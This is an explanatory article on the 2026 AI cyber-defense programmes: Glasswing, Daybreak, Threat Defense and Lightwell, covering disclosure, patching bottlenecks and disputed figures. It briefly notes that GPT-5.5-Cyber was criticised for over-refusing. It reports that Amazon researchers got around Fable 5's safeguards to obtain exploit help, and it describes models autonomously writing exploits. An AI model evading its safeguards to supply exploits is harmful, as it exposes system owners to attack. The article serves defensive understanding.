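# Project Lightwell, Google AI Threat Defense and the AI cyber-defense launches of May 2026

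## How software flaws get fixed, and what AI changed by May 2026

Google AI Threat Defense and Project Lightwell are commercial programmes for repairing security flaws in software. Google launched Threat Defense on May 27, 2026, and IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced Lightwell the next day. *Introducing Google AI Threat Defense to help you outpace the adversary* (deSouza, 2026) describes a platform that Google sells to companies for their own systems, in which AI models look for weaknesses, rank them by the danger they pose in practice and write fixes. Project Lightwell deals with open-source software, code that anyone may read, use and change. IBM (2026) described a $5 billion commitment and more than 20,000 engineers who, with the help of AI, will repair open-source code and supply tested fixes to subscribers. The market is large, since open source underpins 70–90% of modern software,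 according to an estimate cited on OpenAI's *Daybreak* page.

AI companies and security firms had made at least seven similar launches in the seven weeks before. They were responding to AI models that can find software flaws and write working attacks on them with little human help. Most of the launches rest on the premise that finding flaws has become easy and that defenders are now held up by fixing them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), posted on June 22, calls patching the new bottleneck. Whether that is true depends on which steps take the most time between the discovery of a flaw and the day a company is safe from it.

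### From private report to public release

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. Many bugs, such as a button that does nothing, are not vulnerabilities. *Handling vulnerability reports recipe card* (2026), guidance from CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source projects, lists three things a vulnerability can compromise: confidentiality, integrity and availability. An attacker might read secret data, change data without permission, or take down a service. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a vulnerability.

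An old flaw in curl shows the usual course of a fix, and curl's developers published the dates. Curl moves data across the internet, and other programs use it through libcurl, a library (ready-made code that a program calls on for a particular job). According to curl (2012), Dan Fandrich reported on December 22, 2011, that libcurl did not properly clean up the addresses it received before using them with mail servers. The developers wrote a first patch that same day and released the repaired version, 7.24.0, on January 24, 2012, 33 days after the report.

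Those weeks follow a routine that security people call coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The Open Source Security Foundation's (OpenSSF) *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* explains it for maintainers, the people who run open-source projects and decide which changes to accept. The project itself is called "upstream" because everyone else takes the code from there.

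A fix starts with a private report. The guide asks maintainers to acknowledge the report within a day or two and then work out whether it describes a vulnerability, an ordinary bug, a deliberate design choice or a feature request. Few people are available to do this sorting. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers were responsible for more than 90% of the code added in a year. A bad report can take those developers as many hours as a good one. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, described how the reports it receives have changed in daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). The project first received a run of worthless AI-generated reports, and it closed its bug bounty, the scheme that paid for reports. Since about March 2026, Stenberg has been dealing with what he calls "high quality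 chaos".

If the flaw is real, the maintainer and the reporter agree on an embargo, a period in which they keep it secret while the project prepares a fix. The length varies widely. On the mailing list where operating-system distributors share news of such flaws, the limit is 14 days and less than 7 is preferred. CERT/CC, a US coordination centre, publishes after 45 days whether or not a fix exists, with a few exceptions. Google's application security policy sets a 90-day deadline. The AI company Anthropic also works to 90 days, or to about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner, according to the May 22 update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), its programme for finding flaws with AI.

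The longer an embargo lasts, the more time an attacker has to find the same flaw independently while users are unaware of the danger. But ending it before a fix is available reveals the flaw to every attacker when users have nothing to install. Deadlines exist because, according to OpenSSF, many suppliers without one left their users exposed. Embargoes also become riskier as flaws become easier to find, since a second discovery becomes more likely.

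During the embargo, the maintainers write the patch in private, because testing it in public would show an observant attacker where to look. This means fewer people review the change, so it may fail to fix the flaw or may break something else. GitHub, where many projects keep their code, offers private workspaces for this work, but when OpenSSF wrote its guide, they could not run a project's automatic tests, so maintainers had to run the tests on their own machines.

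The maintainers also request a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. CVE-2026-5194, for instance, marks a flaw that Anthropic's model found in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could use the flaw to forge certificates and set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. Many organisations follow the catalogue even when they miss a project's own announcements, so they may not learn about a fix that has no CVE.

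A project may give 1 to 30 working days' advance warning to users who run its software on behalf of many others, such as cloud providers, so that they can prepare. It then publishes the new release and a description of the flaw on the same day. It may hold back the details of how an attack would work, but OpenSSF thinks this delays attackers by a few days at most, because they can compare the old code with the new and see what changed.

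A fix also reveals where the flaw is. Time to exploit is the number of days between a fix becoming available and the first known attack, and it is negative when the attack comes first. A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone attacks before a fix is available. Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), uses the term more loosely, for any flaw the developers did not know about, so its "thousands of zero-days" had not necessarily been attacked.

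### Why the fix arrives late

Remediation is all the work needed to remove a vulnerability from running systems, from writing the patch to testing and deploying it. When an upstream project releases a patch, its part of this work is finished, but its users have barely started theirs. Anthropic (2026), which keeps a public tally of the flaws its models have found, cautions that an upstream patch does not guarantee that the fix will be widely installed.

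Curl's 2012 advisory listed four options for users, in order of preference: upgrade to 7.24.0, apply the patch to their own copy and rebuild it, rebuild it without the three affected mail protocols, or turn those protocols off at runtime. Each would probably have taken an afternoon for someone with only one program to fix.

A large company first has to find out where it uses libcurl. A library that a program needs is a dependency, and dependencies can have dependencies of their own. A developer might pick a library for downloading reports, which needs a second library for network connections, which needs libcurl. The second library and libcurl are transitive dependencies, which means that another dependency pulls them in, and the developer may never have heard of either. IBM says that it uses more than 62,000 open-source packages and has deep expertise in over 10,000, so by its own account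 even a company of its size lacks deep expertise in most of the packages it uses. A company that keeps an up-to-date software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists every component in a program, can search it for the flawed library.

Once the company has found the library, it can check reachability, which means whether an attacker could get to the vulnerable component in the system as deployed. For example, a program that used libcurl with the mail protocols disabled was not exposed to Fandrich's flaw. A correct assessment saves a lot of work, but wrongly deciding that a component is unreachable leaves the system vulnerable while everyone believes it has been checked.

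Companies pin their dependencies, meaning they keep each library at the exact version they have tested and change it only when they choose to. Pinning makes the program come out the same every time they build it, and prevents an upstream change from breaking it overnight. It also keeps a tampered-with release from being installed automatically. But pinned versions get old, and the fix for a flaw usually comes in a new version.

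In an example from OpenSSF's guide, version 1.0.0 of some software has a flaw, but the patch is incompatible with that version, so users have to move to 1.7.0 or later. Suppose a bank has a payment program pinned to 1.0.0. The fix may be only a few lines long, but to get it the bank must also take every other change made between the two versions. A function that the program calls may now expect different input, in which case the bank's developers must find and rewrite every call to it. Version 1.7.0 may also need a newer version of a second library, one that another part of the program cannot yet use. Google's product has to deal with the same problem, and deSouza notes that when a library's behaviour changes, developers may have to change several components together. If the flawed library is a transitive dependency, the bank may also have to wait for the project in between to accept the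 new version.

After all that, the bank can start testing. It has to check that payments still go through and that the overnight run still finishes by morning, and it may need to show the results to an auditor before anyone changes the live system. The change then waits for a slot in the maintenance calendar. Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Are You Ready For The Patch Wave?* (2026) describes the usual cycle for security teams, who identify vulnerabilities, test updates, deploy patches and start again. A bank with a few hundred programs on the same library repeats this process for each one, often with the same testers. Upgrading to the latest version can therefore take months of work, even when somebody wrote the fix in a day.

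One way around this is a backport, a fix written for a new version of a library and adapted to an old one. The bank keeps 1.0.0, adds only the few lines it needs and has much less to test. But someone has to write the backport, and the library's maintainers often won't. OpenSSF tells maintainers to make updating easy "at least" for people on the most recent release, and volunteers have little reason to maintain versions from years ago. IBM and Red Hat have long maintained and patched the open-source components inside their own products, but customers have mostly been responsible for the many independent libraries outside them.

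### What changed in spring 2026

In spring 2026 AI models began to find flaws and write working exploits at a scale that neither maintainers nor companies could match. They work as agents, which means they carry out a task in many steps, using tools. The prompts, tools and control program around a model are called its harness. In April Anthropic reported that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of severe flaws, nearly all of them without human steering. By May 22 the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a mailing list on open-source security. A severe flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Early in May Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer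 of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, urged all organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. Computer Weekly quoted his forecast of a "forced correction" for years of technical debt, the problems that build up when developers take shortcuts in software.

The gap between 1,596 and 97 looks worse than it was, because Anthropic was still early in its 90-day window and some projects fix flaws without announcing it. Anthropic had also sent 1,129 reports without an independent check, so some were probably false alarms. Even so, the company conceded that the low count reflected a real problem, because its reports were going to people who already had too many. According to the same update, business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool, used a weaker model to patch over 2,100 flaws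 in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the faster patching largely to these companies fixing their own code, with no volunteers to consult and no disclosure to coordinate. If that is right, writing the patch was never the main obstacle in open source. The figures don't show how long a finished fix waits in a company's queue, a delay that Google and IBM both propose to shorten.

The launches came in this order, with each date taken from the company's own announcement:

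- April 7: Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work.
- April 14: OpenAI expanded its scheme for vetted defenders and introduced a model for them, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).
- April 17: Palo Alto Networks offered a consulting service that uses AI models to find and close weaknesses, in *Introducing Unit 42 Frontier AI Defense* (2026).
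- April 23: CrowdStrike (2026) launched Project QuiltWorks, a coalition with Accenture, EY, IBM, Kroll and OpenAI to find and repair flaws in companies' code.
- May 7: OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).
- May 11: OpenAI introduced Daybreak, which combines its models, its coding agent Codex and outside security partners, in a social-media post that DIGIT's *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* reproduces.
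- May 12: Microsoft presented MDASH, a harness that runs more than 100 specialised agents, along with 16 Windows flaws its engineers had found with it, in *Defense at AI speed* (2026).
- May 27: Google launched AI Threat Defense, with deSouza, the president of its security products, making the announcement.
- May 28: IBM and Red Hat announced Project Lightwell, built around a "clearinghouse", their word for an intermediary that receives reports of flaws and distributes tested fixes.

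## Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing was the first of these launches, and the later ones responded to the model behind it, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had not trained this general-purpose model specifically to attack software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) attributes the model's security skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided. Those improvements made it better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

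### What the model could do

Anthropic's researchers put an open-source project and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, then gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that amounted to asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. It ended with either a bug report and a demonstration, or a statement that it had found nothing. To keep copies of the model from finding the same bug, the researchers gave each a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. Another copy then read the reports and filtered out the trivial ones. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on previously unknown flaws, because a model may recall a known flaw from its training data.

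A thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the total is the fairer price. In FFmpeg, a video-processing library, the model found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers did not rate that flaw critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

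The bigger jump was in writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test setup lacked the browser's sandbox and other outer defences, so these results don't show that the model could take over a Firefox user's computer. Even so, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and woke up to a complete exploit.

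Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes short challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text, and longer simulated attacks on whole networks. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The main simulation was a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model completed the corporate simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10.

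The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone gave it access, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

It is less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. On these, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a margin of error from 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI found no comparable benchmark for finding flaws, but it did find that 21 large organisations had 262% more serious flaws on record in May than their 2025 baseline. However, Glasswing had also paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found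 many of the same flaws for the same money.

The result on curl supports this. Its developers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on the code, and only one of Mythos Preview's five findings was a real vulnerability, of low severity. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Curl is among the most heavily audited libraries in the world, so this is weak evidence about neglected code. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery lay mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. The model can often write an exploit to check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves people reading its reports a lot of time.

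### Why Anthropic restricted access

Exploit writing was also one of the main reasons Anthropic did not make the model generally available. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, were most worried that it could turn a flaw into a complete attack. Carlini and colleagues compare AI models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to favour defenders in the end too, but think attackers could benefit first if AI companies release the models carelessly.

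Glasswing was supposed to give defenders a head start. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By some measures the lead was already gone, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts.

The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in credits for using the model, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source bodies: $2.5 million to OpenSSF and its Alpha-Omega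 project, which helps maintainers deal with bug reports, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits can help find flaws and draft patches, but they don't pay maintainers to review them.

### From candidate to patch

In its May 22 update, Anthropic counted flaws in the partners' own software separately from those in open source. The roughly 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws rated high or critical, the top two severity grades. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. Outsiders can't check the total because Anthropic gave only examples like these and withheld the rest until users had installed the patches.

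Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094, or 62.4% of those examined, were high or critical.

Anthropic then applied that 62.4% to all 6,202, which gives about 3,870. IBM cites this estimate as "nearly 3,900" serious open-source flaws in its case for Lightwell. People had confirmed 1,094 of them. The other 2,800 or so are a projection, which is accurate only if the unexamined reports resemble the examined ones. If the firms examined the most promising reports first, the real number is lower.

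Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It had sent 175 of the reports without an independent check, using the model's severity ratings. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

The table lists these figures beside the totals for all severities from the May and November 2 versions of Anthropic's dashboard.

| Stage | Rated high or critical, May 22 | All severities, May 22 | All severities, November 2 |
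|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | not given | not given |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched upstream | 75 | 97 | 629 |

The May columns cover only Mythos Preview, while the November column includes other Claude models. Not all the reported flaws are among the confirmed ones, because Anthropic sends many reports straight to maintainers. By November, it had reported 3,225 of the 5,087 flaws that way.

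The largest drop comes before any maintainer is involved. People had reviewed 8% of the candidates in May and 17% in November, and Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. Of the 6,009 flaws that the firms had confirmed by November, Anthropic had reported only 1,862 through that route. Some of the rest were duplicates, but the company says it lacks the capacity to report many real ones. The figures support the claim that finding flaws has outpaced every later step, but much of the delay is in checking and reporting, which writing patches faster would not shorten.

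Patching is slow as well. The low number of patches in May was partly due to the 90-day window, but that window had closed by late August for all 1,596 flaws counted in May. Even if all 629 patches recorded in November were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. This figure is rough because unannounced fixes and false alarms still distort the count. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged also fell, from 91% in May to 71% in November, although the newest reports had had little time to get a reply.

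### Disputes over the figures

Early on, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found it odd that almost nothing had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic does publish a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of its description of each flaw it has reported or plans to report. When Anthropic later releases a description, anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. This proves that Anthropic had the description when it published the fingerprint, but not that the flaw was serious or even real.

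In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, reviewed that ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that their contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. The maintainers' lower ratings probably deserve more weight because maintainers know how people use their software and whether an attacker could reach the flawed part, though they may also have an incentive to play a flaw down.

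Garrity also found that the ledger marked 202 flaws as fixed, while the dashboard gave 421. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that by November the ledger's count was 217 and the dashboard's was 629. Neither count is obviously right, and a critic's or vendor's case depends heavily on which one they quote. By the ledger's count, fixes had risen by 15 since September, while the model's candidates had grown by nearly 12,000.

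The share of reviewed findings that Anthropic counts as valid, 94.2% in November, includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers have decided not to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). In November the company lowered its totals for reported flaws after discovering that many were duplicates of its own findings. The percentage also leaves out reports that go straight to maintainers, who get them sooner but have to check them themselves. Curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner as not being vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck.

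### The June withdrawal and wider access

On June 2 Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations, from over 15 countries, to Project Glasswing. They included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. A week later Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block requests resembling an attack. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted Glasswing partners could use it.

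Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those who worked for Anthropic, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

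The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest explanation. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could do the same, and that if the government recalled every model over such a narrow bypass, nobody could release new ones. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

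Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed on X, according to Bove (2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day. It was then still working with the government to restore access for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. The order had not covered Anthropic's other models, so partners could presumably keep scanning with Mythos Preview. But they had lost access to a defensive tool within hours, for reasons unrelated to how they used it.

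Access has widened since then. From August 21, business customers could scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, but could not instruct the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a user who receives only a list of flaws and suggested patches has little opportunity to misuse the model. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source projects. In October it merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted security professionals, creating three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). Vetted defenders can now apply to use the current model, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

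In January 2027, Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter period lowers the risk that someone else will find a flaw before it is disclosed, but projects that already miss the 90-day deadline will struggle to meet the new one.

### Who gets the head start

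Restricted access gives an AI company a say in which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described two months of lobbying by organisations that wanted Mythos Preview, and noted that OpenAI was vetting defenders in a similar way. Most launch partners were already among the world's largest technology companies. Several, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access could help them protect customers and win new ones.

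Anthropic answers that it chose partners by how many people depend on their code. It estimates that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, and a flaw that Microsoft or Apple fixes no longer endangers their users, large or small. Anthropic also agrees that hundreds of thousands of organisations will eventually need such models, but it said in June that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. In the meantime, it pointed everyone else to its public models, which could already find large numbers of flaws.

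This answer is good for shared software but weaker for code that only its owner uses. A regional hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but nobody at Microsoft will scan the booking system that the hospital wrote. How much the hospital lost by waiting depends on how much better Mythos Preview was than older models at finding flaws. If Epoch AI is right that older models were already very good at it, the hospital could have started in April with a model anyone could buy, provided it had staff to check the results and make the repairs.

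## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI also restricted its strongest security models, but it let defenders apply for access, whereas Anthropic picked the first members of Project Glasswing itself. By September, thousands of people at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using the OpenAI models, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

OpenAI uses Trusted Access for Cyber to vet who may use its models for security work and decide how freely they may use them. Daybreak is a product that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. The two names have been harder to tell apart since August, when OpenAI began calling its access tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

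### Who may use the models

A defender may need an exploit to test whether a patch works, and an attacker might ask for the same exploit in the same words. OpenAI's models therefore refuse many security requests from the general public. Classifiers screen the requests, and OpenAI also trains the models to refuse some of them. Trusted Access relaxes these refusals for people OpenAI has vetted.

In May OpenAI showed how the access levels differ using CVE-2025-55182, a critical flaw in a widely used toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit and offered a tool for spotting vulnerable versions instead. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive level, built a tool for attacking live targets and used it to take over a test service.

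OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Blue removes the outer screening from general-purpose models for work such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. Red adds specialised models for writing exploits and for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission).

OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws together. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with normal safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, so Blue makes almost no difference to offensive work. Blue is meant for routine defensive work, which the test doesn't cover. Under Red, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which security researchers had criticised for refusing too much.

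By late November, the help page from OpenAI listed these levels:

| Level | General-purpose models | Specialised cyber models | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Normal safeguards | None | No application needed |
| Blue | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models | None | Individuals and organisations |
| Red | Fewer refusals on newer models too, including GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval | Organisations only |

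OpenAI recommends that most security teams start with Blue, which lets them use GPT-6.2 Astra with its normal safeguards. To get fewer refusals, Blue users have to switch to another model or qualify for Red. In August OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals, but by November individuals could apply only for Blue, although a few still had Red as an exception.

Individual applicants must be at least 18, have a paid plan and prove their identity. They also need a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login, and must stop signing in with a password. Existing users had until October 1 to comply, according to OpenAI. The key makes it harder to get around the vetting by stealing an approved account.

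OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer process for companies. They fill in a form, an outside service called Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then decides whether the company is suitable. Paying OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval, and approved companies don't get access until an administrator switches it on for particular users or projects. Red customers must make staff log in through a single company-controlled system. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests through OpenAI's API only from approved network addresses.

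These checks are better at establishing who a user is than whether the user has permission to attack a given system. An approved tester could still enter the address of a server they have no permission to test. To limit that risk, OpenAI relies on legal declarations, monitoring and the remaining safeguards. It also forbids customers from sharing their access with clients, so a security firm that wants to build the models into its own product must join a separate partner programme.

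### From repository to proposed patch

Codex Security, the part of Daybreak that scans code, has been available as a research preview since March. The May launch paired it with versions of GPT-5.5 for security work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak uses Codex Security to identify risky attack paths*. OpenAI's *Codex Security*, the product's documentation, and the June announcement from OpenAI describe roughly this sequence:

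1. The customer connects a repository, where a project keeps its code and the history of changes to it. The agent reads the code and writes a threat model, which describes what the system does, what it trusts and where an attacker might get in. The customer can correct it.
2. The agent goes through the repository one set of changes at a time, looking for likely flaws and checking whether an attacker could reach them.
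3. It tries to reproduce each promising flaw in an isolated environment, to weed out false alarms before anyone has to read about them.
4. It ranks the findings and shows the severity, the affected code and the evidence for each.
5. It writes a patch for the cause of the flaw and tests the result.
6. A person reviews the patch and can turn it into a pull request, a formal proposal to change the code.

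For a payment program, the customer might add to the threat model that one component handles card numbers and another only draws charts for staff. A flaw in the first component should then rank higher than a similar flaw in the second.

Daybreak can also import a backlog of findings from other scanners, check them and write patches. OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity* describes Daybreak Defense Factory, which customers can use to run scans and patching remotely, and a plugin that scans on their own machines and keeps the findings there.

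### What the published results show

Most of the published figures come from OpenAI. *Codex Security Agent* (2026), a guide to the product, reports that during the trial before the March release, noise fell by 84%, over-reported severity by 90% and false positives by 50%. These figures compare the tool with an earlier version of itself, and without the starting rates a buyer can't tell how many false alarms to expect. A 50% drop could be from 60 false alarms per hundred findings to 30, or from 10 to 5.

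By June, Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. People had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and the software had judged about 500,000 more to be fixed. OpenAI gave no total number of findings, so the share that customers fixed can't be calculated. The larger count is weaker evidence for the patches, since a flaw can disappear when a developer rewrites or deletes the code for some other reason.

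OpenAI's use of the method on its own systems is more informative. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a security sprint involving more than 250 people and over 100 service areas. Agents identified 37% of the findings as duplicates. They reproduced 19.5% of findings on running software, and the false-positive rate after this step was 0.81%. Engineers later had to undo 0.53% of the fixes. The page includes neither the number of findings behind these percentages nor any outside confirmation of them.

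Codex wrote all the patches in the sprint, so most of the difficulties OpenAI describes were in other steps. Setting up environments where agents could reproduce flaws delayed the checking. At first, people had to ask around to find the right team for each flaw. OpenAI then gave the agents ownership records, and teams accepted 90.6% of assignments. Follow-up checks found that some patches had been merged into the code but had not reached all the running systems. This fits the view that remediation is the bottleneck, though writing patches was only a small part of that work.

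OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet for open-source projects in June. Security engineers check the models' findings and patches before maintainers see them, and the projects set the priorities. According to the autumn version of OpenAI's Daybreak page, the work covered 65 projects and had produced 1,885 issues, 661 patches and 458 patches that maintainers had accepted.

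Maintainers had thus accepted 69% of the patches. That is encouraging beside Glasswing, where by November projects had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported, though the 12% is a share of reports, many of which nobody had checked first, rather than of finished patches. Projects also volunteered for Patch the Planet, so their maintainers were probably more willing to respond. The larger drop in OpenAI's figures, from 1,885 issues to 661 patches, comes before maintainers decide whether to accept a patch. Some of those issues may be duplicates or false alarms, and one patch may fix several.

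### GPT-6 Cyber and the wider offer

The first GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, not more capable. In June, OpenAI introduced a version trained to be better at security work. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, the new version scored 39.5%, against 25.95% for GPT-5.5. On CyberGym, which only requires the model to reproduce known flaws, the gain was much smaller, from 81.8% to 85.6%.

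In August, the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test of finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributed this to the specialised model's shorter reports. GPT-5.6-Cyber also found two flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, that together let an attacker escape one of the engine's protective layers. Google fixed the problem, so this finding is better supported than OpenAI's count of over 400 flaws in an operating-system kernel it did not name.

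OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5. It wrote working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux flaws it reproduced, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same harness, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). This comparison favours GPT-6 Cyber because Sol was not OpenAI's specialised model of that generation. GPT-6 Cyber also scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Neither score is comparable with the June figure of 39.5%, because OpenAI has since rebuilt its version of the test.

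Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, and that Mozilla has fixed many of them. The security lab Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model it is based on, but stronger on long tasks with many steps. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own tests.

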